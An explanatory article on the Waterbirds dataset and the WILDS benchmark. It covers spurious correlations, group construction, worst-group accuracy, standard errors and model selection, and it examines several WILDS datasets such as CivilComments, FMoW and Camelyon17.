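# The Waterbirds dataset and the WILDS benchmark as tests of robustness to distribution shift

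## Distribution shift, spurious correlations and groups

Waterbirds and WILDS are public resources for testing whether a machine-learning model stays accurate under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data it trains on and the data it later has to handle. Waterbirds is a single dataset of images in which birds cut out of photographs are pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets with fixed scoring rules, covering applications such as tumor detection, wildlife monitoring and the moderation of online comments. Papers often mention the two together, and some wrongly treat Waterbirds as part of WILDS.

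### A gull in a forest

Suppose a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. It classifies most of them correctly, but it mistakes an ordinary gull in front of a bamboo forest for a landbird. The error comes from the training photographs, where nearly every waterbird had water behind it, so the background predicted the correct label almost as well as the bird did.

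Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to produce this failure. In their training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background would therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly.

In Waterbirds, the background is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that goes with the label (the correct answer) in the training data but does not determine it. This link is called a spurious correlation. The two labels and two backgrounds combine to form four *groups*: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land, and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land, such as the gull in the bamboo, and landbirds on water don't follow the usual link, and they have few training examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced a training method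 that researchers have tried on Waterbirds, calls these two the *minority groups*.

Researchers have to choose which attribute to use, along with the label, to form groups. Sagawa and colleagues relied on prior knowledge of which correlation was likely to mislead a model, which was easy for Waterbirds because they had built the correlation into the dataset. Its four groups are defined by bird type and background alone, so scores by group might not reveal that a classifier relied on lighting or on the size of the bird in the frame.

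### How a network learns from the photographs

The classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers divide their examples into three parts. They use the *training set* to fit the weights and the *validation set* to compare versions of the network and pick one. The score they report comes from the *test set*, which they don't use in either of those steps.

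Datasets are commonly split into training and test sets at random, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in its 2021 introduction to WILDS. Training and test examples then come from the same distribution, an assumption known as i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). A random split fairly tests how the network will do on more data like its training data, but it is a poor test of how the network handles gulls in forests, because they are as rare in the test set as in the training set and hardly affect the score.

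The *loss* measures how wrong the network's output is on one example. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard way of training, adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all training examples. It does this in small steps, each using a batch of images. One full pass through the training set is an *epoch*.

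Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so researchers rarely train a network on it from scratch. They usually take a network that has already learned to classify a much larger collection of pictures, a stage called pretraining, and continue training it on the birds, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) takes this typical approach with ResNet-50, a widely used image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a new final layer turns those into two probabilities, one for waterbird and one for landbird.

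Researchers have to fix some settings in advance, called *hyperparameters*, such as the size of each step or the number of epochs. They usually try several values and keep whichever does best on the validation set.

A large network can also *overfit*, which means it learns accidental features of its training images that do not recur in new ones, and its accuracy on new images suffers. Measures against overfitting are called *regularization*, and two of them matter for Waterbirds. An L2 penalty keeps the weights small by adding the sum of their squares, times a constant, to the loss. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted all the training images.

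### Why a good average can hide a failing group

ERM has no notion of groups, but its objective splits neatly along them. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples, then

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \times (\text{average loss within group } g).$$

Average accuracy weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land, the smallest group, make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. A classifier that got only those images wrong would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%.

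Sagawa and colleagues measured the size of this effect by fine-tuning ResNet-50 with ERM in three settings. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training set, and the "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy.

| ERM setting on Waterbirds | Worst group, training images | Average, test images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 epochs | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
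| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Early stopping after one epoch | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |

With early stopping, the classifier has respectable average accuracy but misclassifies about fourteen in fifteen images from its worst group. The formula explains both this row and the one above it. A regularized network cannot fit every training image, so some errors remain, and the average loss is lowest when they fall on a group with little weight in the average.

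The top row needs another explanation, because there the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. With almost no loss left in any group, the size of a group's share no longer matters much. Yet accuracy on new images was only 60.0% for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the *generalization gap*, the drop in performance from training images to new ones, which was small on average but large for the worst group. Small groups are more prone to overfitting. The network plausibly classifies most images by their background and memorizes the few exceptions individually, using details that don't help with new images. The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

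*Agree to Disagree* (2022), a paper on training sets of models that differ from one another, attributes a network's preference for the background to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to use the simpler of two features that both predict the label. In the clearest version of this argument, the two features predict the label equally well. On Waterbirds, the bird is right 100% of the time and the background only 95%, so simplicity has to outweigh a small disadvantage in accuracy. That seems plausible, because open water is simpler to recognize than the differences between a tern and a sparrow.

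Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets whose spurious correlations nobody had introduced deliberately. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard settings, ERM reached an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither, and words such as "never" tend to go with contradiction. The corresponding accuracies were 82.5% and 65.7%. Much of the later work uses both datasets alongside Waterbirds.

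### Two kinds of shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift, and the difference decides which remedies are even possible.

In a *subpopulation shift*, the same kinds of example appear in training and testing, but in different proportions. One example is a filter for toxic online comments. Comments that mention a particular demographic group may be a small part of the training data, and a filter with good average performance can still wrongly flag harmless comments because they mention Black people. The aim is good performance on every subpopulation, so the usual score is the model's performance on its worst subpopulation. Waterbirds is also a subpopulation shift, because all four groups occur in training and the test set changes their proportions by dividing each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds.

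In *domain generalization*, the test data come from sources that were absent from training. In WILDS, a *domain* is the recorded source or category of an example, such as its hospital or user. For example, ecologists use models to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras left in the wild. A model trained on the existing cameras then has to work on new ones, where the vegetation, light and angles differ. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for the WILDS conference talk, David, Kundaje and colleagues report a macro F1 score of 47.0% on cameras used in training and 31.0% on new ones. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

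Under a subpopulation shift, the training set contains some of the rare examples, and a researcher who knows which they are can give them more weight. This is impossible for a new camera, because the training set has no pictures from it. Researchers instead hope that a network trained on many cameras will learn patterns that also hold for new ones. Koh and colleagues note that the methods for the two settings have been quite different.

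Some real applications involve both domain generalization and subpopulation shift. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to identify land use in satellite images. The test images are from later years than the training images, so the task involves domain generalization over time. It also involves subpopulation shift over regions, because a model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. Koh and colleagues classify five of the ten WILDS datasets as pure domain generalization, four as mixtures, and only the toxic-comment dataset as pure subpopulation shift. Nine of the ten therefore involve domain generalization, which Waterbirds does not test.

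### Where the two resources come from

Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang at Stanford and Tatsunori Hashimoto, then at Microsoft, created Waterbirds. Their paper was mainly about a training method, *group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. They needed a dataset in which they could control the strength of a correlation. The paper came out in 2019 and appeared at ICLR in 2020, so citations of Waterbirds give either year.

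WILDS followed about a year later, from a team of 23 that again included Sagawa, Koh and Liang. *WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced seven datasets on December 14, 2020. Version 1.1 added one for code completion. In July 2021, *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement* (Sagawa, 2021) added two more, of wheat fields and of microscope images of cells. This brought the total to ten, so results from before that month cannot cover the whole benchmark.

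In their survey of earlier benchmarks, Koh and colleagues group Waterbirds with datasets whose shifts come from synthetic changes to images, such as ImageNet-C, which adds noise and other corruptions to photographs, and Colored MNIST, which changes the colors of handwritten digits. They see value in synthetic shifts because these are well defined and isolated, so an experimenter can change the background, keep the bird, and know what caused the change in accuracy. But they caution that robustness to such shifts "need not transfer" to the shifts of real deployments, and they meant WILDS to complement the synthetic tests. They cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but reduced it on satellite images. Neither example involves Waterbirds, so later experiments still had to test how well Waterbirds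 results carry over.

Waterbirds is not one of the ten datasets listed in the documentation of the WILDS package, the software that downloads the data and computes the scores. It is easily mistaken for one because the package's code supports it. The July 2021 release notes mention a change in how the package calculates average accuracy on Waterbirds, and *Agree to Disagree* used the package's training, validation and test splits, describing them as the official version from "the WILDS suite". But a dataset can be in the package without being part of the benchmark. The same release notes describe ENCODE, a genomics dataset that the team added to the package but deliberately kept out of the official ten.

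*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) reports results on "WILDS-Waterbirds", which resembles the names the benchmark gives its own datasets, such as Camelyon17-wilds. The four group sizes in that paper add up to the original 4,795 training images, with the same 56 waterbirds on land, so the different name does not indicate a different training set. Other researchers get Waterbirds without using the WILDS package. For example, *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models through their internal representations, directs readers to the Group DRO project's archive at Stanford.

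## How Waterbirds is built and scored

Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds with a script that recorded each bird's background, so nobody had to label the backgrounds by eye.

### Birds and backgrounds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. CUB labels each photograph with its species and includes a *segmentation mask*, which marks the bird's pixels. The script uses the mask to cut the bird out of its original background.

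Sagawa and colleagues grouped the 200 species under two labels, waterbird and landbird. Waterbirds are seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other bird is a landbird. The label depends only on the species, so an albatross is a waterbird even if the original photograph shows it on grass. A few labels are wrong, and some later experiments use corrected ones.

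The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The water backgrounds are pictures of oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are pictures of bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, the script places 95% of each type of bird on the matching background and the rest on the other one.

The script is public, and researchers can use it to make variants with other backgrounds or group sizes. But Sagawa and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that running it does not reproduce their dataset exactly, because the random choices differ. Researchers who want to compare their results with published ones therefore need to download the finished images.

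### Group sizes in the three splits

CUB has an official split into training and test photographs. Sagawa and colleagues kept it and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. The table shows the resulting group sizes, as listed in *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *ExMap* (2024) gives the same numbers.

| Split | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total |
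|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

Only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds, and only 5% of those stand on land. That leaves 56 training images of waterbirds on land, or about three for each of the 17 kinds of waterbird listed above.

The 95/5 rule applies to both kinds of bird, but a land background is a much stronger cue than a water background because landbirds are much more common. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, while 85.2% of the 1,241 with a water background show a waterbird. The background is therefore more misleading for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on water.

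In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear on a land background and half on a water background. About 22% of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background doesn't help predict the label.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. Under the 95/5 rule, the test set would have contained about 64 waterbirds on land, and the validation set only about 13. With 13 images, a single extra mistake lowers the group's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. Researchers cannot manufacture more examples for CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs. By the counts in *Mind the GAP*, its test set has nearly 20,000 images but only 180 images of blond men. The much smaller Waterbirds test set has 642 images in each of its smallest groups.

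Few real projects would have a balanced validation set like the one in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that in a typical application, researchers might create a validation set by randomly dividing the available training data, which would leave it as skewed as the training set. They balanced theirs to compare training methods under stable hyperparameters. They expected a skewed set to make tuning for the worst group "more challenging and noisy".

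### Worst-group accuracy and the weighted average

Papers usually report two numbers for Waterbirds. Let $a_g$ be a model's accuracy on the test images of group $g$, and let $n_g$ be that group's number of images in the training set, out of $n = 4{,}795$. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{training-weighted average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, a_g.$$

Worst-group accuracy is useful because nobody knows in advance how often each group will appear when a model is in use. The model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies $a_g$, so apart from measurement error, it cannot be lower than the worst-group accuracy for any mixture of these groups. For this reason, Rudner and colleagues call worst-group accuracy the natural goal under a subpopulation shift.

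The training-weighted average weights the accuracy on each group by that group's share of the training set: 73.0% for landbirds on land, 3.8% for landbirds on water, 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 22.0% for waterbirds on water. This undoes the balancing of the test set, so the average estimates in-distribution performance, which is the model's accuracy on new images with the same mixture of groups as the training images.

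Consider a classifier that uses only the background. It correctly classifies every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, and it misclassifies all the others. Its scores are

$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} \approx 95\% \ \text{(training-weighted)}, \qquad \frac{2{,}255 + 642}{5{,}794} = 50\% \ \text{(plain average over test images)},$$

and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The next table sets it beside some other imaginary classifiers.

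| Classifier | Training-weighted average | Plain average over test images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Is right 90% of the time in every group | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The classifier that ignores the bird has a higher training-weighted average accuracy than the one that is right 90% of the time in every group, but its worst-group accuracy is lower than a coin flip's. The early-stopped ERM model from the previous section was also far below chance on its worst group, at 6.7%, so it misclassified almost all of those birds rather than guessing at random.

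The classifier that always answers "landbird" also gets 0% in its worst group, although it never uses the background, so a low score alone does not show that a model relies on the background. Waterbirds are the less common label, and a model that favors the common label will do badly on them against any background. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water helps show whether the background is responsible, because the script assigned the backgrounds at random and the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

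Averages from different papers are comparable only if both used the same weights. For example, a model might score 99% on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water, 70% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water. Its training-weighted average would be about 97%, but its plain average over the test images would be about 88%. A reader who confused the two averages could think one model was better when only the weights differed. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it uses no weights.

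### How much of a difference is noise

A score on 642 images is an estimate of how a model would do on all images of that kind, and a different sample of 642 would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests of language models, but the formulas apply to any test that marks each answer right or wrong. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in a measured accuracy $a$ on $n$ images, is

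$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points on the 642 test images in each waterbird group and 2.6 points on the 133 validation images. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is about 87.7% to 92.3% on the test images and about 85% to 95% on the validation images. If the worst group is one of the landbird groups, which have 2,255 test images each, the standard error is about 0.6 points.

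Sagawa and colleagues printed such errors beside their results. Their best Group DRO model had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, with an error of 1.1 points. A simpler method, which sampled all four groups equally often during training, had 88.0% with an error of 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2},$$

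which is about 1.7 points here. The gap of 3.4 points is twice that, so it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. For two models near 90% that are one point apart, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Such a gap says little about which model is better.

This calculation is too pessimistic if both models were tested on the same images. Some birds are hard for almost any model, perhaps because they are small or partly hidden, and if the sample happens to contain many of them, both scores fall together. A paired comparison takes this into account. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual images, Miller gives the standard error as

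$$\text{SE}_{A-B,\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Suppose that model A misclassifies 64 of the 642 waterbirds on land and model B misclassifies 58, and that 45 of these mistakes are on the same images. Model A is then wrong alone on 19 images and model B on 13. The shared mistakes cancel out, so the difference of 6 images, or 0.9 points, depends only on the 32 images where the models disagree. The models' errors have a correlation of about 0.7, so comparing them image by image lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.6 to 0.9 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally because it adds precision without requiring more data. Even so, the difference is only about one standard error. A one-point gap would be convincing only if the models disagreed on just a handful of images and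 nearly all of those favored the same model.

A paired comparison of two models on Waterbirds requires each model's answer on every image, so a reader who has only the percentages from two papers has to use the unpaired formula. Pairing also works less well if the two models have different worst groups, because their worst-group accuracies then come from different images.

Taking the minimum also lowers the score slightly when groups are tied for worst. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on both waterbird groups. The two measured values will differ by chance, and worst-group accuracy takes the lower one, so on the test set it will be about 0.7 points too low on average. This doesn't happen to a model with one clearly worst group, so the measure is slightly unfair to models that treat the groups equally.

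Accuracy also varies between training runs, because different random choices in training produce different weights. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods, training each model five times. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the method.

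Many papers report only this spread between runs after the "±" sign. It leaves out sampling error, the uncertainty from which birds happened to be in the test set, because every run uses the same test images. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.8 ± 0.1% for one version of its method. That 0.1 points is less than one image in 642, so it cannot include sampling error. A reader who took it as the full uncertainty would be far too confident about small differences.

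### Choosing a model with group labels

Researchers have to choose a model before computing a test score, because a training run produces a candidate after every epoch and each hyperparameter setting requires another run. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the usual procedure on Waterbirds, which is to keep the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Researchers then compute that model's accuracy on each of the four groups in the test set and take the weighted average. This is still the convention, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses it both to choose hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training.

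The procedure requires the background label of every validation image, so a method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for its result. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured this dependence by selecting models on average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a dataset of online comments, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points for the seven methods. ERM lost 15.6 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

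Those averages may overstate the loss on Waterbirds. Half of its validation images come from the two minority groups, so a classifier that uses only the background has an average validation accuracy of just 50%. On a skewed validation set, the same classifier would score about 95% and look like a good choice. Selecting models by average accuracy on the balanced set therefore gives much of the benefit of group labels without using any. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports good results on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or model selection, and acknowledges that the method likely benefited from the balanced validation set. When a paper reports using no group labels, it is worth checking how the models were chosen and on what mixture of images.

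Even with group labels, choosing a model is noisy, because the choice often depends on only 133 validation images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and dataset. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land and their errors were independent, the best validation score among them would typically be about 95%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the winning validation score still tends to be too high. The test score does not have this bias, because the test images are not used to choose the model. However, the chosen model may not be the best candidate.

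Tuning for the worst group can backfire when data is scarce. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning to predict well for many groups at once, compared tuning for the worst group's loss with tuning for the total loss in a simulation where the two goals conflicted. Tuning for the worst group improved that group's loss with 26,000 training examples per run but was unreliable with 260, where for one algorithm it could leave the worst group with a higher loss than tuning for the total did. The experiment did not involve Waterbirds, whose validation set has more than 260 examples. But if that validation set had kept the 95/5 rule, it would have had only about 13 waterbirds on land, and the standard error on them would have been about 8 points at 90% accuracy. Tuning for the worst group would then have been close to guesswork unless the candidates were far apart.

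### Known cues and unknown ones

A model with high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still classifies birds correctly when the background, a cue that researchers identified and labeled in advance, suggests the wrong class. This is a narrower property than general robustness.

Suppose that waterbirds in CUB are more often in flight than landbirds, and that a network has learned to associate spread wings with waterbirds. The script changes only the background, so the link between wings and label is about as strong in the test set as in training. The cue would help the network classify flying gulls on either background. It would cause mistakes on perched gulls, but these would be spread over both waterbird groups, and the network could still have a respectable worst-group accuracy. To expose the problem, someone would have to suspect it and label the birds' posture.

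Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on overall accuracy only for mixtures of the four groups as they are in the test set. If the birds within a group change, the group's accuracy can change too. When the 2025 paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets changed the mix of species within the minority group, most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

The test backgrounds are new pictures, but they show the same types of scene as the training backgrounds: ocean, lake, bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. The bird species are also the same. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model performs in types of surroundings absent from its training data, such as city streets or snow.

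Waterbirds shows each bird on only one background. Its three splits total 11,788 images, one for each photograph in CUB, so the effect of the background has to be estimated by comparing different birds. A researcher could use the script to paste every test bird onto both land and water, then count how often the model's answer changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing images in this way reduced the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% in the most extreme condition.

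## How WILDS defines domains, groups and splits

The shift in Waterbirds comes from a script that pasted birds onto backgrounds, while WILDS uses data that hospitals, ecologists, companies and others had already collected. Koh and colleagues created most of the shifts in WILDS by how they split the data into training and test sets, usually by domain, such as the hospital a tissue sample came from.

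### Domains as parts of a mixture

Each example in WILDS has three parts, written $(x, y, d)$. For a picture from a wildlife camera, $x$ is the picture, $y$ is the species and $d$ identifies the camera. Every domain $d$ has its own distribution of examples, $P_d$, and the training and test distributions are both mixtures of these:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

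The weight $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of the training data that comes from domain $d$, and $q_d^{\text{test}}$ is its share of the test data. Only the weights change between training and testing. The appearance of the examples from a given camera and the frequency of each animal there stay the same.

Let $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ be the set of domains with a training weight above zero, and $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}$ the same for testing. The two kinds of shift are then

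$$\text{domain generalization: } \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \varnothing, \qquad \text{subpopulation shift: } \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}},\ q^{\text{test}} \neq q^{\text{train}}.$$

Suppose there are three hospitals, A, B and C. If the training data comes from A and B and the test data from C, the task is domain generalization. If 95% of the training data comes from A and 5% from B, and the model has to do well at B, the problem is subpopulation shift.

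Under a subpopulation shift, the error on the worst domain is an upper bound on the error for any mixture of those domains, as with the four groups in Waterbirds. There is no such guarantee in domain generalization, where researchers usually minimize the average test error, because the formal definition assumes no relation between the training and test domains. Generalizing from hospitals A and B to hospital C is feasible only because real hospitals resemble one another.

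In FMoW, the satellite dataset that combines the two kinds of shift, the domain $d$ is a pair of year and region. The pair "2016, Africa" never occurs in training, although other pairs that include Africa do.

WILDS domains are usually defined without reference to the label, whereas Waterbirds groups combine the label with the background. Waterbirds still fits the formula if each group counts as a domain, with the group's share of the training set as its training weight.

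### Which datasets qualified

Koh and colleagues set three criteria for the datasets in WILDS. The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. The split and the score had to reflect a real use of the data, which they judged with experts in each field. The training data also had to contain information a model could use to learn to be robust, which they call "potential leverage". In practice, this meant that the training data came from several domains, with each example's domain recorded.

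WILDS gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on nighttime ones, which is an unrealistic shift because any serious dataset for that purpose would include both. It treats realism as a matter of degree. For instance, conservationists may want to know how many animals of each species there are, and identifying the species in each picture is a less realistic but still useful substitute.

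| Dataset | Task | Domain | Number of domains | Examples | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the species in a wildlife-camera picture | Camera | 323 | 203,029 | Domain generalization | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor in a patch of lymph-node tissue | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 | Domain generalization | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell sample received | Experimental batch | 51 | 125,510 | Domain generalization | Average accuracy |
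| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 lab tests | Scaffold (structural family) | 120,084 | 437,929 | Domain generalization | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Locate the heads of wheat in a field image | Imaging session | 47 | 6,515 | Domain generalization | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Identities mentioned | 16 groups | 448,000 | Subpopulation shift | Accuracy on the worst group |
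| FMoW | Identify land use in a satellite image | Year and region | 16 × 5 | 141,696 | Both | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate a village's wealth from a satellite image | Country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | 19,669 | Both | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating from a review's text | Reviewer | 3,920 | 539,502 | Both | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
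| Py150 | Predict the next token of Python code | Code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 files | Both | Accuracy on class and method names |

Two counts given here differ from those in the WILDS paper's overview. The overview lists 523,846 images for FMoW, which is the size of the whole source collection, while the splits contain 141,696. It also lists 2,586 Amazon reviewers, but that count includes only one of the two sets of reviewers who are absent from training.

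The size of the drop depends on which tokens are scored. The Py150 metric counts only class and method names, because programmers mainly use autocompletion for those. Accuracy on these names falls from 75.4% in familiar repositories to 67.9% in new ones. Accuracy over all tokens, including punctuation and keywords that are much the same everywhere, falls only from 74.5% to 69.6%.

### Validation on yet other domains

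Waterbirds has three splits, but six of the WILDS datasets have five: train, val, test, id_val and id_test. The id_val and id_test sets are in-distribution, meaning they come from the training domains. In domain generalization, train, val and test each come from different domains. In iWildCam, for example, the training pictures come from 243 cameras, the validation pictures from 32 others and the test pictures from another 48.

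Researchers can therefore tune a model on a shift similar to the one in the test set without using the test domains. Koh and colleagues compared this with tuning on the in-distribution validation set, using ERM on six datasets. On Camelyon17, tuning on the out-of-distribution validation set raised test accuracy from 65.8% to 70.3%. On the other five datasets, the results differed by at most 1.2 points.

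### CivilComments and its overlapping groups

CivilComments contains comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment for toxicity, and the majority view set its label. Crowdworkers also marked whether the comment mentioned each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The domain $d$ is the list of these eight yes-or-no answers, which describe the comment's content, not its author.

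Koh and colleagues assigned whole articles to the splits at random, which gave 269,038 training, 45,180 validation and 133,782 test comments. The test set therefore has about the same mixture of comments as the training set, and the shift comes from the scoring. For each identity $k$, they compute the true positive rate, the share of toxic comments mentioning $k$ that the model flags, and the true negative rate, the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The score is the lowest of these 16 numbers:

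$$\text{score} = \min_{k}\ \min(\text{TPR}_k, \text{TNR}_k).$$

This is the same as worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. Without the split by label, a model could be 90% accurate on comments that mention Christians and on comments that mention Muslims, even if its errors were mostly missed abuse in one set and mostly harmless remarks flagged as abuse in the other.

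The 16 groups overlap. One harmless comment, which asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, counts in two groups, while a comment that mentions none of the identities counts in none. This departs from the mixture formula, where every example has exactly one domain, so the score is not a lower bound on accuracy for every possible mixture of comments. A model could do worse on comments that mention two identities together than on either group as a whole. Koh and colleagues note this risk, but such comments are too rare in the data for reliable estimates.

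ERM reaches 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. It is weak at detecting toxic comments, and flags only 57.4% of those that mention other religions, for example. That group has 520 test comments, so the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.2 points.

Part of the 36.2-point gap arises because toxic comments are a minority of the data and ERM is less accurate on them in general, whichever identities they mention. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often in training, without using the identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Some groups may also be harder to label consistently, because people disagree about what counts as toxic.

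### FMoW and the region that fell behind

FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, contains satellite images from over 200 countries, each labeled with one of 62 categories of building or land use. The 76,863 training images were taken before 2013, the main validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the 22,108 test images in 2016 or later. Training and test images also show different places, so a model cannot succeed by remembering a particular building.

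The in-distribution test set has images from before 2013, which makes it possible to see what the passage of time does to each region. These are the accuracies of ERM:

| Region | Test images from before 2013 | Test images from 2016 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

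Africa is one of the two best regions on the older images and by far the worst on the newer ones, while the overall average falls by only 6.7 points. Researchers see the problem only if they test for shifts in time and region together.

Scarce training data alone is not enough to explain the gap, since the model does well on Oceania, which has the fewest training images. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may differ more from the regions with plenty of data, or may have changed more over the period. They also found a different mix of land uses in Africa, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. But they saw no comparable change in the mix between the earlier and later years, so it is unclear why the model did so well on the older African images.

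### Camelyon17 and the fifth hospital

Camelyon17 consists of patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch is 96 pixels square and is labeled by whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumor. In each split, half the patches have tumor in that central region. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and earlier work had identified staining as the main source of variation.

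The 302,436 training patches come from three hospitals, the validation patches from a fourth, and the 85,054 test patches from a fifth. Koh and colleagues deliberately made the split hard by testing on the hospital whose patches looked the most distinctive.

ERM is 93.2% accurate on other patches from the training slides, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Over ten training runs that differed only in random seed, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, twice that at the fourth. Some runs produce a model that works well at both new hospitals, but the training and validation data don't reliably show which.

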